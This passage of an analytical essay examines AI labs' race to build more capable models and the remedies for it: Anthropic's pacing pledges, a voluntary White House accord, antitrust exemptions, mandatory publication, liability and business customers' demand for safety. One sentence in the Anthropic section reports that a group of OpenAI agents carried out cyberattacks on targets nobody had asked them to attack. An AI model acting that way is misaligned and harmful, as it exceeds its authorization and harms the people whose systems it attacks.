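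Removing a lab from the model also removes its chips, which makes monopoly look very safe. If two real companies merged, the new company would own both sets of chips and could use them all for research. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the industry's total resources fixed, and they also find that more firms means more speed. Gan tried another version in which each lab adds the same danger however many labs there are. In that version, an extra lab can make the others slow down, but the total risk still rose in every case he calculated.

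Even if a merger slowed the race, it would raise prices, as in the earlier example, where buyers paid $70 for something that competing firms had sold for $50. The government would lose the alternative suppliers that gave it leverage over Anthropic. A monopoly is also hard to undo, as the government found with Alcoa and Bell, whereas a limit on speed can have an end date.

### What Anthropic has promised to do alone

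In September 2026, Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks worse (Amodei, 2026). He had come to believe that companies needed to slow down because AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry and a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

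His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

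Anthropic committed only to the first step. Its outside evaluators may find that the company is moving too fast, but their presence doesn't slow it down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period before a developer could use a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

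Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, and less in practice, because Anthropic could keep using its previous model for research. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the time Amodei said he wanted.

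Anthropic has also made a larger sacrifice by delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and it says it will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready. Six weeks is almost half of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured over the best open-weight model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

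The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days roughly shows what Anthropic is unwilling to give up on its own. The Straits Times attributes the gap to pressure from investors and the need to keep up with rivals. Gan's table suggests why the company might hesitate. When one of three labs almost stops, the other two slow down somewhat, because each now has only one serious rival. But this achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that all three would achieve under a common rule, and the lab that nearly stopped has probably lost the race.

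Amodei thinks a leading company can also improve its rivals' behaviour by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, which usually makes those companies more interested in the practice. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, since competition for staff can reward safety without anyone planning it.

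Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this practice but thinks it can mislead, because candidates may praise whatever they expect Anthropic to value. He also objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a faster race while setting them an example, and Amodei himself accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. Setting an example should work best for safety practices that rivals can adopt without falling behind, such as letting in outside evaluators. Slowing down would put a rival's lead at greater risk.

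### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that each company developing frontier models should have four layers of protection:

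- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including any risk that they could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

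The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and adds no legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't mention how fast companies develop AI. In his model, better safety work alone has a limited effect because labs race harder when racing is less dangerous. If each lab raises safety's share of compute from 5% to 25%, research rises from 50% to 75% and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%. The same safety share under a common rule would lower the probability to about 4%.

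The accord could still do some good. An auditor might catch a company that was careless rather than rushed, and the audits could train the inspectors that a future limit on speed would need. But the accord does not require companies to publish the audits, so customers and investors may never learn which company did badly.

### Who would gain from a shared slowdown

Many people in the industry now say they would like to slow down together. In a July letter, AI company employees wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked for the US government's support (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). But American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to compete less, so a shared slowdown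 might need a new law or an exemption.

Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, thinks the companies have another reason to want an agreement not to compete. Customers can switch chatbots at almost no cost, so each company has to keep paying for better models just to keep its customers. An agreement would let them all stop this spending, and he suspects that fear of superintelligence could persuade the government to permit it. Anthropic's accounts don't support Doctorow's claim that the companies lose money on every new customer, but his point about their motives doesn't depend on it.

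In the earlier contest for a $90 billion prize, each company's expected profit rose from $10 billion to $25 billion when they all spent less. This would be true even if AI were perfectly safe, so a company's support for a slowdown is weak evidence that it believes AI is dangerous. A slowdown could also help the leader keep charging extra for its better product, because rivals would take longer to catch up. Amodei argued in September that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

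Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. For example, a law could require every developer to do the testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators will stay independent if they sit beside Anthropic's staff, earn far less and might want to work there themselves. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that backing to be more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop a huge fraud at the energy company Enron.

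In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They don't oppose all safety talks, but want them to follow a proper structure.

The best reply is that current law can discourage cooperation even when cooperation would help the public. According to a Lawfare article, this problem is sharpest for a coordinated pause. The article quotes a leading developer as saying it expects that it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. If the developer means it, fear of a lawsuit could help prolong a race that none of the companies wants. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, makes a similar case for joint safety testing and sharing information and resources.

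Another article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could protect companies' cooperation on safety without passing a broad antitrust exemption, perhaps by copying the existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also say that they will judge good-faith safety research under the "rule of reason". Under that rule, courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, whereas they condemn price-fixing without considering its benefits.

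Other safeguards could deal with the critics' main worries:

- **A hidden cartel.** The law could protect agreements about safety and research speed but not about prices, customers or how much service to sell. Gan draws a similar line, though he doesn't claim that it would make an exemption harmless. Customers' bills would provide a check. A limit on research should free chips to serve customers, so if companies slowed their research and then also raised prices or rationed service, regulators should suspect a cartel.
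- **Protection for the leaders.** The limit could apply only to developers at the frontier, so that smaller ones could catch up. It could also expire on a fixed date, as a patent does, unless Congress renewed it. Leaders would then risk losing part of their advantage, and a company that wanted a slowdown only to protect its lead would have less reason to ask for one.
- **Captured evaluators.** The government could make their access compulsory, pay them from a fee on every developer, and stop them from taking a job at one for a few years.
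- **Secret cheating.** Gan notes that a lab could still improve its odds by secretly breaking the common rule. Evaluators would therefore need to see how a company uses its chips, as well as its finished models.

China is harder to deal with. Doctorow warns that an American pact would leave the field open to Chinese open-weight models, which he estimates are only four months behind. A slowdown of a year or two would last several times as long as that lead and could erase it, although followers may also progress more slowly when they have less to copy. Amodei wants to keep export controls while seeking cooperation with China. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That may be true of a few months' delay, but a much longer one would probably need an agreement with China.

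If Congress set the speed limit itself, companies would not have to negotiate one among themselves and would have less need for an exemption. Trump has resisted new AI safety rules, but his administration has intervened in some cases. Fortune reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models. Delaying a release keeps a useful product from customers, but it slows the race only if the developer also has to stop using the model for research.

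### Publishing discoveries

Requiring every lab to publish each discovery about making models more capable as soon as it is made could slow the race without any limit on speed. No lab could then get ahead, so each lab's research would bring the danger closer for all of them without giving it a private advantage to offset the risk. In Gan's model, the labs slow to the same pace as under a common rule. But the requirement would also discourage useful research, which is the problem that patents are meant to solve.

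Gan warns that publication would be much less effective in practice than in the ideal case. A lab that published three months late would keep a three-month head start, which would raise its odds against a rival by about 25% in his model. Labs could also keep some findings private. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom he leaves out, and criminals.

Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment suggest that companies are unlikely to publish this much voluntarily. Safety findings are easier to share, and Amodei hopes that rivals will adopt the ones Anthropic publishes. Sharing them could make each lab's models safer, but it doesn't remove the reason to race, because a lab can tell others how to prevent accidents without losing its lead.

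### Making companies pay for harm

Liability leaves companies free to compete but changes what competition rewards. In the earlier subscription example, a careless rival could undercut a seller that paid for a $5 precaution. If courts made sellers pay for the harm they caused, the rival would save $5 but owe $50, so skipping the precaution would no longer let it charge less.

Karpf cites Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission could do much more to hold AI companies responsible. In his November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also supports keeping existing liability. He thinks companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulations. But he doesn't think liability is enough without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees. Amodei would also let states pass stricter safety laws than Congress in most areas.

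A company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer can expect to pay at most $10 billion. It would refuse to spend $20 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, although the public would gain far more than that. Victims also have to prove who harmed them. Someone who loses money to an AI-written email may have no idea which company's model wrote it.

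Gan's table gives a rough idea of what perfect liability could do. When each lab counts all the danger from its own research, research falls to 3.1% of compute and the probability of catastrophe falls to 33%. The probability stays above 6% because each lab still wants to win the prize. Gan includes only the labs' own losses, so making labs liable for everyone else's losses could slow them further, as long as they could pay.

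### When business customers want safety

Competition can also encourage safety, if the people who choose a product are harmed by its mistakes. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one AI supplier that sells to several competing businesses. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers or a regulator fines it, so it will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes. This gives the supplier a reason to invest in safety even if nobody holds the supplier responsible.

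Suppose extra safety training would cost the supplier $6 million and save each agency $1 million, and the supplier could collect half of each saving through higher fees. With ten agencies, it could collect only $5 million, so it would decide against the training even though the agencies would save $10 million in total. With 20 agencies, it could collect $10 million and would go ahead. In Tsoy's model, a supplier with more business customers invests at least as much in safety as one with fewer. But it may still invest too little, because customers keep part of the benefit and each negotiates its fee separately.

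The agencies can also train the model further on their own data. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes can take bookings from its rivals, so agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profit. This business stealing made labs go too fast in the race models, but it promotes safety here because an agency pays for its own chatbot's mistakes and gains customers by avoiding them. A racing lab gains the prize by going faster, while its rivals and the public bear much of the danger.

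Fiercer competition among customers doesn't always help, though, because it can reduce their profits and give them less reason to invest. As customers' services become more alike, a supplier that charges by the token invests the same amount or less. If it charges a flat subscription, its investment can fall at first and later rise.

Tsoy found that larger fines for accidents and strict enough minimum standards would each increase total investment in safety, but that overly strict standards could drive the supplier out of the market. His main model has only one supplier, so it can't show whether a second one would compete on safety or on speed. It also leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only mistakes that cost the businesses money. If a chatbot helps someone defraud a stranger, neither the agency nor the supplier has a financial reason to prevent it unless the fraud damages their reputation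 or the law makes one of them pay.
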